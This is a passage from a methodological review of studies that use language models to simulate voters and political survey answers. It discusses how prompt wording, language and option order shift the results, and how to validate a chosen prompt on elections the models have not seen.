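Several of the eight texts leave out information, although the paper describes them as neutral versions with minor rephrasing. The version that gave 36.2 percent includes facts about inflation and border crossings, as well as sentences about which voters would like each candidate's policies. The version that gave 58.6 percent omits most of those facts and all of the sentences about voters. The range therefore reflects changes in content as well as wording. A cleaner test would keep every fact and change only the phrasing.

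The same study also reports two very different results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Georgia, both with neutral background text. The Democrats lead by 2 points in one, and the Republicans lead by 22 points in the other. The appendix contains a long and a short neutral text, which may explain the gap. Readers need the exact text of each prompt to investigate such a gap, and the persona checklist also asks researchers to publish it.

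Zhou and colleagues also tried to stabilise the answers with a long set of instructions that begins by telling the model it is not an AI, but saw only minor improvements. The instructions also ask for doubts, sudden realisations and emotional reactions, so this test can't isolate the effect of "not as an AI".

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) is the most systematic work on this problem. The researchers gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, both without a persona and in five political roles. They also varied the prompts' instructions, framing, answer format and order of options. Testing every combination would have taken 134,400 prompts for each role, so they sampled 300 that covered each setting about equally.

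They then divided the variance of a model's score, C, into two parts:

Var(C) = average of Var(C | prompt) + variance of the average C for each prompt.

The variation in a model's scores has two parts. The first is the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same. The second is the effect of changing the prompt, which includes the contributions of language, instruction wording and other known factors, plus a remainder. Language was one of the largest factors and often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

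Some researchers make a model always choose its most likely answer so that repeated runs agree. Debevc and colleagues found that with less randomness, answers became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, especially in the Qwen models. A simulation that gives identical results on every run may therefore give different ones when the researcher rewrites a sentence of the prompt.

A score near the centre is weak evidence of balance. Gemma's smallest model scored near the centre in every role, but its answers were split evenly between the two directions, as they would be by chance. To keep simple habits, such as always picking the first option, from looking like opinions, the researchers reversed the order of the options and their labels. Without this step, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end.

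When the largest Gemma model was told to be a centrist, its share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from about 60 percent to between 21 and 26 percent. But the share of left-wing answers to economic questions fell only from 71 to 64 percent, and the share of libertarian answers to social questions hardly changed. A prompt like this could therefore make survey answers look more moderate while barely changing simulated votes.

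This study measures models' political positions and how much the method shifts them, but without a human benchmark it can't show which prompt best represents real voters. Its approach would still be useful in the 16-prompt experiment. Writing three versions of each prompt would raise the cost from $40 to $120 and would show whether the effect of a part is larger than the effect of rewording it.

### Elections held back from the tuning

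When you choose the best of many prompts, it looks better than it is because some of its success is luck. Cummins measured this with 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. After splitting them in half, Cummins searched 252 set-ups for the one that best reproduced the correlation between the questionnaires in the first half. That set-up missed the real correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second, which was more than the real correlation itself.

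The same procedure worked much better on the American election survey, which had 500 respondents. The best set-up's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Cummins thinks the larger sample probably explains the difference. Picking the best of 16 prompts based on five elections is closer to the first case, where the sample was smaller.

Kang held back the June 2022 local elections to test the reweighting method, but the debiasing prompt had no equivalent test. Kang wrote the prompt's four parts after seeing 97 percent of moderates vote progressive "across all tested elections", then compared it with the bare prompt on elections whose results were already known.

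A researcher could develop a prompt on elections up to 2022 and confirm it on those of 2024 and 2025, but both the researcher and the models may already know the results. South Korea's June 2026 local elections are a better choice because they took place after Qwen3 and EXAONE came out, so the models can't have learned the results. The safest option is to publish the prompt, the model version and the forecast before a vote, such as South Korea's next parliamentary election, due in 2028.
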